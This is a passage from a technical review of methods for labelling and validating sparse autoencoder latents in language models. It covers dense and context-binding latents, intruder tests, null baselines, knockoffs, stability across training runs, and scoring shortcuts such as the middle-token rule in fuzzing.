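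Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents overall. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts and that others combine several dense signals, since SAE training does little to separate signals that are nearly always present together. They chose their cutoffs for illustration, and some latents meet two of them. At layer 25, initial letters account for 20 percent of dense latents and the entropy directions for 40 percent, so that layer is probably better explained than most.

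The 21 dense initial-letter latents at layer 25 are a fifth of all dense latents there, which implies about 105 dense latents among some 16,000. Although they are few, each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them.

### When the meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents are the clearest case of latents that do something specific but that a fixed label fails to describe. They occur mainly in the middle layers and are active on long runs of tokens. One pair at layer 12 separates facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

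Sun and colleagues tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. They let the model continue the text normally, and then again while steering it toward each latent in turn. To steer, they removed the part of the activation that lay along the pair's directions and added the chosen direction at twice the latent's earlier strength in that text. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each continuation as more like the phrases of one latent, more like those of the other, or unclear. When steering changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction 76.5 and 81.5 percent of the time for two of the pairs, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the effect had no consistent direction.

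They then repeated the judging with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge called 53 to 80 percent of continuations unclear, compared with 2.4 to 5.1 percent when the phrases came from the same text. Some of that gap is expected because the continuation of a text about casinos will resemble other phrases from that text whatever the latents do. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the latents matter, although it comes from selected pairs and a single judge.

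The labels for one of these latents show the same problem. When the explainer saw five examples from one text, it produced labels such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" and "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". With five examples from different texts, it produced vague labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The specific labels are false for the latent in general, and the vague ones would fit almost any text. A standard pipeline draws its excerpts from many documents, so it will tend to produce vague labels.

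A better label would describe the role: "marks one of the two topics that the current text moves between". Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is abstract and hard to put into words, and they note that, for any latent, an explainer may base its label on the context that the examples share. A verdict of "no shared pattern" based on examples from many texts would still have missed an effect that steering can reveal.

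### The case for treating dense latents as artifacts

Google's interpretability researchers have tried to get rid of dense latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the Gemma 3 models that were trained with an extra penalty on latents that are active too often. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the penalty "prevented the formation of high-frequency features". Senthooran Rajamanoharan is an author of both *Gemma Scope 2* and the paper by Sun and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups of researchers.

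A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, an earlier post about such penalties, objected that frequent latents might be the axes of a real dense subspace. Splitting them into less frequent latents could then improve interpretability scores while making the SAE a worse account of the model. The retraining experiment supports this objection. If the dense signal is in the activations, a penalty on the SAE can't remove it from the model, so the SAE must either spread the signal over other latents or fail to reconstruct it.

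*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) provides stronger evidence for artifacts. Massive activations are extremely large values that occur in a few entries of the activation at a few token positions. Models use them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. Because of these large values, a single direction, the first principal component, held 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested.

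An SAE can reconstruct this direction in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. Two latents can then point along

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

and an equal amount of each adds up to a multiple of $v$, because the parts along $u$ cancel. The choice of $u$ and $\theta$ is arbitrary, so each training run can settle on different latents. Delisle and Tan call them tiles. Removing one tile also upsets the cancellation. With $\theta = 80°$, removing one of the two latents causes about eight times the squared error of removing both, so each looks extremely important by itself.

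In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Labels for such latents are also poor. In one test on Pythia-1.4B, labels for the top-ranked latents predicted activation with an AUROC of only 0.551, compared with 0.732 after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. A simpler remedy is to keep the SAE unchanged and drop every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the living latents.

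Naihin and Stambler found a related artifact, in which some latents in standard SAEs respond mainly to the length of an activation. A standard encoder responds to both length and direction, although most recent models rescale activations before each layer reads them. Swapping the directions of two random activations disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. Latents with no counterpart in an SAE that largely ignores length were active 22 times as often on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest quarter. Any label about the topic of the text would be false for such a latent, but length may carry some information, since the standard SAE did better on sentiment.

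These results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues, whose classes come from Gemma 2 2B. Delisle and Tan found no such instability in the Gemma 2 models, where 87 percent of the top 50 latents recurred in the 2B version and 92 percent in the 9B version. In their SAE for the 2B model, two latents closely aligned with the dominant direction recurred in every run, which fits the opposed pair that Sun and colleagues describe. Tiles are also not necessarily dense, since in Llama-3.1-8B they are active almost exclusively on the first token of a text. Massive activations are therefore a reason to check a latent's direction rather than rely on how often it is active.

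### A screening rule

The 10 percent density threshold does not separate meaningful latents from meaningless ones. Of the 114 initial-letter latents at layer 25, 93 fall below it, including one that is active on 0.6 percent of tokens and promotes words beginning with "br". These 93 have the same kind of function as the denser ones. High density is therefore a reason to test a latent differently rather than to declare it meaningless.

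| Activity in the sample | Next step | Entry if no label results |
|---|---|---|
| None | Try other kinds of text without calling the explainer | Too little data, with the sample size |
| Fewer than about 80 varied excerpts | Collect more text, or accept only a label that predicts almost perfectly | Too little data, with the number of excerpts |
| More than that, on up to 10 percent of tokens | Run the standard pipeline | No pattern found |
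| More than 10 percent of tokens | Run the tests for dense latents | No pattern found, with a list of the tests |

For dense latents, the checks that take the least compute should come first. If the SAE's weights show that a latent has an opposite partner, the pair should share one label. Comparing the latent with the first principal component and with activation length can identify likely artifacts, which the pipeline should set aside for a retrained SAE. Correlations with position and word class, and the list of tokens the latent promotes, can identify several of the known roles.

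If these fail, the explainer should get several excerpts from one document at a time, so that it can detect a topic that stays the same within each document but changes between documents. Steering can then test the proposed role. Steering takes more work than counting, but Sun and colleagues spent less than $20 on their judge model.

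## Testing for a shared pattern before writing a label

When a label scores badly, either the component has no pattern or the explainer missed it. A pipeline can help separate these cases by testing whether the activating text has anything in common before trying to describe the pattern. If a person or a model can reliably tell a component's activating text from other text, there is a pattern, even if nobody can describe it yet.

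### Intruder detection

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts a 2009 test of topic models in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a list. It uses passages of text instead of words. Suppose a latent is active on words for cancelling an event. The software sorts the latent's activating passages into ten groups by strength, picks one group at random and draws four excerpts of 32 tokens from it, such as "the match was called off" and "her flight was cancelled". It then adds an outsider, a passage that activates other latents but not this one. It marks the active tokens in the four excerpts and about as many random tokens in the outsider, so that the number of marks does not reveal which one is the outsider. A person or a language model gets the five excerpts as a numbered list and picks the outsider. The latent's score is the share of correct picks over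 many lists, and guessing gives 20 percent.

The researchers ran the test on SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and acted as the human solvers themselves. They averaged 65 percent accuracy across 56 latents, and 78 percent on the excerpts with the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and about one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose scores had the 0.85 correlation with human scores, usually scored lower than people did. On a set of 40 latents, the scores of two people had a correlation of 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B found the outsider only 27 percent of the time, so using it as the solver would make many latents with a clear pattern seem to have none.

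People saw only 10 to 20 lists per latent, so some latents that scored above 30 percent may have no pattern either. A solver guessing on a latent with no pattern will score at least 30 percent about a third of the time on 10 lists and about a fifth of the time on 20. With the 50 lists Claude got, guessing produces 16 or more correct picks only 3 percent of the time.

A high score shows that a latent has a pattern, but it may have more than one. Suppose a latent is active equally often on chess openings and on baking soda. Its four excerpts all share a subject in one-eighth of the lists and split evenly in three-eighths, and in both cases the outsider is the only excerpt without a match. In the remaining half, three excerpts match and the solver has to guess which of the other two is the outsider. A careful solver would score about 75 percent on this latent, which is better than the average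 in the experiment. The score would fall toward chance only if the latent had many unrelated subjects.

Low scores are ambiguous because the solver sees only the text that activates the latent. A latent that is active on unrelated words but promotes "her" and "she" as the next word would fail. The context-binding latents of Gemma 2 2B, whose meaning changes between documents, would also fail unless all the excerpts came from one document.

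The researchers also tested whether latents mean the same thing at every activation strength. In this version, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weakly activating excerpt from among four of the strongest 51 percent of the time. If each latent marked only the presence of one concept, the result would have been close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. This is another reason not to base a label on the strongest examples alone.

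Human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores but only 0.50 with detection scores. Fuzzing and detection both depend on a label, so some latents may have a pattern but a poor label, and these are worth sending to a better explainer. A test that takes less compute replaces the solver with a small model that measures how similar the passages are. Its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.48, probably because it compares whole passages and makes little use of the marks.

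### Scores from untrained models

A solver that guesses scores 20 percent, but other questions need other comparisons. A null is a version of the system that lacks the property of interest. If the null scores as well as the real system, the score is not evidence of that property.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. One version was the untrained model. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. They labeled 100 latents per SAE with EleutherAI's pipeline and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the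 trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest ones.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise. The same word then produced a different input every time it occurred. Labels for this control scored close to chance, so the scorer did not accept just any label.

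Random weights can produce good scores because they scramble the input without erasing it. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of $D$ are the matching directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list is the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real transformers are not linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a nonlinear step also preserve this kind of structure and may strengthen it.

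The latents did differ between the trained and randomized models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on the word "papers" and another on "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread across different tokens. In the randomized models, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents that responded to many tokens still had accurate labels.

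The labels can still be true despite these results. "The word 'papers'" correctly describes a latent that responds to that word, even if the model has learned nothing. But a high average score is no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues draw the same conclusion, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. The noise control is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether to write a label at all, and the trained model's labels clearly outperform it.

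An explainer also missed a pattern in the randomized models. One latent was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but its label described nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". Intruder detection might well have caught this, since the same three letters would have been marked in every activating excerpt.

A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarized the replies of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results are valid, but that the labeling pipeline partly explains them. Earlier work found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues note that label scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers in the study by Bricken and colleagues, and that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from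 trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because its concepts are already sparse in the input, while a useful chess concept need not be rare.

### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One baseline froze the decoder directions at random values throughout training. Another let them move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder directions. On Gemma 2 2B, a scorer classified passages with 90 percent accuracy using labels from a fully trained SAE and 88 percent using labels from the SAE with the 0.8 limit.

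That small gap is less damaging than it looks because a label describes when a latent is active, which depends mainly on the encoder, and both decoder baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The restriction on the decoder is also loose. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part three-quarters as long as its random part, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

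The frozen encoder is the best null for labels, and its scores were much worse. Still, about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, so their labels were fairly accurate even though random directions determined when they were active. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators also found patterns in random directions in BERT. A component can therefore have a pattern that justifies a label without being one of the model's own units.

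Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They ran the label test only once per SAE, so small differences may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite. He found that two of them should not be used and that the others gave noisy results when rerun on the same SAE.

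### False discoveries and knockoffs

Even a sound test produces false positives when researchers apply it to thousands of components, just as a few worthless labels for rare latents get perfect scores by chance. Statisticians have methods for keeping the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, below a chosen level.

The share of passes that are false depends on how common real patterns are. A pipeline might test 10,000 latents with 50 intruder lists each and require 16 correct picks. If 1,000 of the latents have no pattern, about 30 of those will pass, a tiny share of all passes. If 9,000 have no pattern, about 280 will pass alongside at most 1,000 real ones, so more than a fifth of the passes will be false.

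Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called knockoffs to SAE latents. The goal was to find latents that help to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar took 4,096 labeled sentences and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. For each latent, the software generated a knockoff, an artificial variable that imitates the latent's correlations with the other latents. It did so without using the sentiment labels, so a knockoff has no information of its own about sentiment. A classifier then learned a weight for each of the 1,024 variables, under a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. Each latent's score is the size of its own weight $\beta_j$ minus that of its knockoff's weight $\tilde\beta_j$:

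$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

For an irrelevant latent, this score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents far below zero therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones are equally far above it. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

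With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

If the guarantee holds, on average at most 10 percent of the latents selected this way carry no information about sentiment beyond what the other latents carry. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the 512 latents represent "noise or spurious correlations" is too strong. A latent that responds only to Korean text would fail the test even if its meaning were clear. A latent could also fail because another one carries the same information, or because its effect was too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method does not explain what the selected latents represent. Knockoffs can identify latents relevant to a labeled task, but a relevant latent may have no pattern that anyone can name.

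The guaranteed 10 percent limit may also not hold here, because it requires knockoffs that match the real distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative, and many are exactly zero on most inputs. An irrelevant latent and its knockoff may therefore get different weights just because their values have different distributions.

### Stating the alternative hypothesis

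In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the case that interpretability research has similar false positives, and that correcting for the number of tests will remove only some of them. Researchers should also state an explicit alternative hypothesis, meaning a specific account of how the same result could arise without the mechanism they claim to have found. They can test it by running the same analysis on $B$ null systems and comparing the scores $T_b$ with the score $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ from the real system:

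$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

A small $p$ means the null systems rarely do as well as the real one. With 20 null systems, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 0.05.

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict sentiment from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than chance at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies. This comparison measures what training added. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives passing through layers with random weights.

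The meaning of a result therefore depends on the null, so a pipeline should record which null it used. The table lists several nulls that suit model components.

| Null | What it removes | What a better score than the null shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of unrelated excerpts | Any common pattern | The component's excerpts share something |
| Random directions in the same activations | The SAE's choice of direction | The SAE's direction is more coherent than a random one |
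| A model with random weights | Everything the model learned | The result depends on training |
| A trained model with noise for embeddings | The consistent link between a word and its activation | The activations carry information about the text |
| Shuffled task labels | The link between the text and the task | The component is relevant to the task |

The closest control for a verdict of "no shared pattern" is a set of unrelated excerpts. In intruder detection, a good control would take each of the four activating excerpts from a different latent and keep their real marks. A solver should then identify the intruder no more than 20 percent of the time, which is chance among five excerpts. If it does better, the random marks in the intruder must look different from real ones, and the benchmark for a component with no pattern should be higher than 20 percent.

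The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Labels that people use only to browse a model might be exempt, but labels that support a safety claim would not be.

Its main concern, however, is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same system equally well, a problem that nulls do not solve. When this happens, researchers should report the whole set instead of picking one arbitrarily. SAEs have this problem because two training runs on the same activations can produce different latents.

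### Latents that reappear across training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in each one had no match in any of the others.

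Latents that appeared in more runs had labels with higher detection scores on average. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same on a larger scale with 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs), and about a tenth were unstable (at most 5 percent). Perfect label scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents, although each label was tested on only 14 passages. Among labels that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of those for unstable latents and 32 percent of those for stable ones.

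Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones more reliably than label scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but some labels still scored high.

Latents that appear in only one run can still be clearly interpretable. Paulo and Belrose describe one that activates on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, while its match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a label that scored 0.56. They picked their examples to show this contrast, but they also report that a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE had high scores. One run may use a latent for a concept that another run leaves out.

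Gerasimov and colleagues explain many unstable latents differently. The directions of these latents change from run to run but lie in much the same lower-dimensional subspace, as if each run used different axes for the same region. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was recognizable across runs. In such cases, as with some dense latents, it makes more sense to label the subspace than each latent.

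Stability also depends on how researchers train the SAE. On the same layer of GPT-2, SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation had fewer than 1 percent unstable latents, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A latent can also reappear without having a clear meaning, as the recurring latents along the dominant direction in Gemma 2 2B do.

Stability should therefore raise or lower confidence in a verdict without deciding it. A latent that fails intruder detection and has no match in other runs is a strong candidate for "no shared pattern", once the pipeline has checked its effects on the output. If a latent passes intruder detection, it should get a label even if only one SAE contains it, with a note that another run might not find it. Checking stability requires training at least one more SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single GPU.

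## Scoring a proposed label

After a component passes a test for a shared pattern, the pipeline still has to check that the label describes that pattern correctly. It usually does this by scoring the label and dropping it if the score falls below a threshold. A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would probably have scored lower. In the standard tests, labels that are far too broad can score almost as well as correct ones, and a simple rule that ignores the label can outscore language models that read it.

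### Balanced accuracy

Detection and fuzzing consist of yes-or-no questions, and many test sets have more of one answer than of the other. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia that contain 20 excerpts that activate the latent and 5 that do not. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 80 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt:

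$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts and rejects. $TN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of inactive excerpts that it rejects and accepts. Suppose the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 activating excerpts and rejects 3 of the 5 inactive ones. Its plain accuracy is 21/25, or 0.84, but its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6)/2, or 0.75. A scorer that accepts every excerpt gets (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, the same as guessing. With only five inactive excerpts, a single answer can change the score by 0.1, so the score of one latent is a rough measurement.

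### High scores without reading the label

Chen took 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small and the 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for them. In each test, a scorer, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had judged whether the marked tokens fit the label. The scorers' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. Chen then tried answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label or the text, and got a balanced accuracy of 0.979.

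The rule works because of how the software builds the excerpts. It crops each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of cases. Fuzzing marks the active tokens, so the ninth token almost always has a mark. In the inactive excerpts, the software picks tokens to mark with a random number generator, but it resets the generator each time, so the marks fall in the same places and hardly ever on the ninth token.

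A second rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969. In activating excerpts, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the maximum activation. To decide how many tokens to mark in the inactive excerpts, it counts every active token, however weak the activation. The inactive excerpts therefore average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in the activating ones.

Chen also derives a limit for any rule $g$ that reads only the marks:

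$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in how often any property of the marks occurs between activating and inactive excerpts. If the middle token had a mark in 97 percent of activating excerpts and 1 percent of inactive ones, TV would be at least 0.96, and a rule based only on the marks could score 0.98. If the marks had the same distribution in both, no such rule could score above 0.5.

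The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in the inactive excerpts fell at random positions, about a fifth of those excerpts would have a mark on the middle token, and the rule would score 0.880. That is still above the scorers' average, but the rule would win in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is consistent with chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

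The language models showed no sign of following the marks, although a scorer could do well that way. For the first 50 latents, Chen checked three scorers on the excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts with no middle mark and rejected all 5 inactive excerpts with one. This sample is too small to rule out a weak influence from the marks. Scorers did do better on latents where counting the marks works better, but those latents may just have sharper patterns. When Paulo and colleagues used fuzzing, random labels scored close to chance, so their scorer evidently depended on the label.

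How the excerpts are built matters more for an absolute threshold than for a ranking. Chen had Jev, a commercial model, simulate activations for 49 latents on Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts and on 64-token passages of ordinary text where the peak could be anywhere. Scores averaged 0.478 on the cropped excerpts and 0.331 on ordinary text. The two sets also differed in length and in their share of inactive text, so cropping may not explain the whole gap. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and a preregistered test did not show that cropping had reordered the latents. A threshold set on cropped excerpts would therefore be too strict for ordinary text. Chen also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of text and examples changed scores more than SAE design did.

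Other pipelines also have shortcuts. EleutherAI's current code always marks the same position in inactive excerpts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978 on test items that Chen built with the code. The code also takes 10 of its 50 test excerpts from the set already shown to the explainer. OpenAI's simulation data lists the five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five gets a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 was not given the order.

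Chen proposes reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label and the scorer's result with a different component's label. The score counts as evidence only if it beats the rule and the result with the wrong label does not. On ordinary text, Jev passed, with 0.331 for real labels, 0.013 for shuffled ones and 0.015 for the best rule based on a fixed position. Neuronpedia's stored scores don't pass, at least on the reconstructed marks. Because a shortcut comes from the test set rather than from a single label, a pipeline can run this check on a few hundred components before scoring the rest.

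Test designers can also remove the shortcuts. Cutting passages at random positions removes the clue from the middle token. For fuzzing, Chen suggests copying the marks of a random activating excerpt onto each inactive one. Chen proved that this would limit any rule that uses only the marks to an average score of 0.5, but did not build such a test. Even without shortcuts, a test shows only that a label predicts activation, which labels for models with random weights can also do.

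### Labels that are too broad

Balanced accuracy corrects for an uneven test set, but it can be high for a label that is much too broad when the component is rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and its label fits those 10 and 90 others. A scorer that applies the label perfectly predicts activity on all 10 active passages and on 90 of the 9,990 inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 9,900/9,990)/2, or 0.995, even though the latent is inactive on 90% of the passages that fit the label.

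The missing quantity is precision, the share of passages fitting the label that really activate the component. It depends on how common the component is. If the component is active on a share $p$ of passages, and the scorer accepts a share $r$ of active passages and a share $e$ of inactive ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,e}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.001, $r$ is 1 and $e$ is about 0.009, so precision is 0.1. Measuring such a small $e$ takes a lot of text, because with only 50 random inactive excerpts, this label would have a 64 percent chance of a perfect score.

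In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for this weakness. They took units whose correct concept they knew and removed half of the inputs that the concept covers, to imitate a label that is too narrow. Separately, they added random inputs until the concept covered twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good metric's score should drop by at least 0.001 for nearly every unit. Balanced accuracy dropped for 98.7 percent of units when the label was too narrow but for only 53.7 percent when it was too broad. Most failures came from rarely active units. In simulations, nearly every metric could detect an overly broad label for units active on more than 10 percent of inputs, but most SAE latents are active far less often.

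Five metrics passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which would be 0.18 for the label that fits 100 passages. But a good metric can't make up for an unrepresentative sample. Correlation failed when half of the test inputs came from the strongest activations, as in OpenAI's simulation scores. It then dropped for only 60 percent of units with labels that were too broad.

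Testing a label only on random text can hide its errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on 0.01 percent of tokens. A random test set may mention neither, so a scorer given the incomplete label "Socrates" could answer no every time and always be right. A pipeline should therefore sample active and inactive passages separately and use the latent's real frequency to estimate precision.

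Harder negatives make this estimate more informative. A negative is a test passage on which the component is inactive. Suppose the explainer gives the label "planned events" to the invented latent from before, which responds to words for cancelling an event. Random negatives, such as a recipe or a court ruling, rarely mention events, so the label looks accurate. A harder negative, such as "the parade drew a record crowd", shows that the label is too broad, because the sentence fits the label but the latent is inactive.

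Ma and colleagues test labels on near misses of this kind, and report that these negatives reveal biases in existing interpretability methods. Their explainer builds a label from separate parts and refines it over several rounds. Delisle and Tan use the SAE to find hard negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. They test each label on up to 50 of these and on 50 random negatives, and report the two results separately. Two models write labels and test each other's, using passages from articles that the explainer has not seen.

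Reporting both results helps identify labels that need narrowing. A label that does well on random negatives but badly on hard ones probably names the right subject too broadly, so the explainer should try narrowing it before dropping it. A hard negative can also lower the score of a correct label. For example, the latent may be inactive on "the gala was called off" only because its value fell just short of the activation threshold. A pipeline can avoid this by excluding passages where the encoder's value came close to the threshold.

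Writing new text from a label can also show that the label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* reports a latent that Neuronpedia had labeled as instructions for web development. Text written from that label did not activate the latent, because it responds to the programming language Dart. This check misses labels that are too narrow, since all text written from them will activate the component. A second test is needed to measure how many real activating passages the label covers.

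Abstract labels need a more thorough search for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looks for text unrelated to reasoning that activates a supposed reasoning latent, and for paraphrases of reasoning that switch it off. It concludes that SAEs can favor simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. A label such as "reasoning" or "deception" should survive both searches before anyone relies on it, because a latent that responds only to a few typical phrases could pass every ordinary test.

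### Labels that many latents share

A label can predict a latent's activity well without distinguishing it from other latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed a public set of 722 hand-labeled latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The set had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 percent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, across 18 layers and four kinds of model component.

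To measure how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to, McCann calculates the uncertainty that remains after reading it. If $n_a$ of the $N$ latents have label $a$, this is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

The result is 2.85 bits, compared with 9.50 bits before reading the label. A result of 2.85 bits is like guessing among about seven equally likely latents.

Detection can't reveal this problem because it tests one latent at a time. If two latents have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which tests a label against the latent's closest neighbors. The software finds, say, eight neighbors that are active on much the same text as the latent. For each neighbor, it draws pairs of passages, one that activates only the latent and one that activates only the neighbor. The scorer reads the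 label and rates how likely the latent is to be active on each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the passage that activates the latent gets the higher rating, so a label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. With four pairs per neighbor, McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as much compute as detection scoring.

McCann did not run discrimination scoring or examine any machine-written labels. McCann argues that machines would repeat labels more than experts do, but this is untested, and an explainer that writes longer labels might repeat them less. The 722 latents are also an unusual sample. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number, gender or pronouns, so overlap may be rarer across a whole SAE. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer, so giving the layer with the label would remove some of the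 ambiguity.

A label that several latents share can still be true. The label "plural nouns" is good enough for finding latents that respond to plural nouns, but not for claiming that "the plural-noun latent" causes some behavior, because more than one latent fits that description. McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. This takes no extra effort, but it would divide a true label's score by 101 if 101 latents shared it, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by slightly rewording the label.

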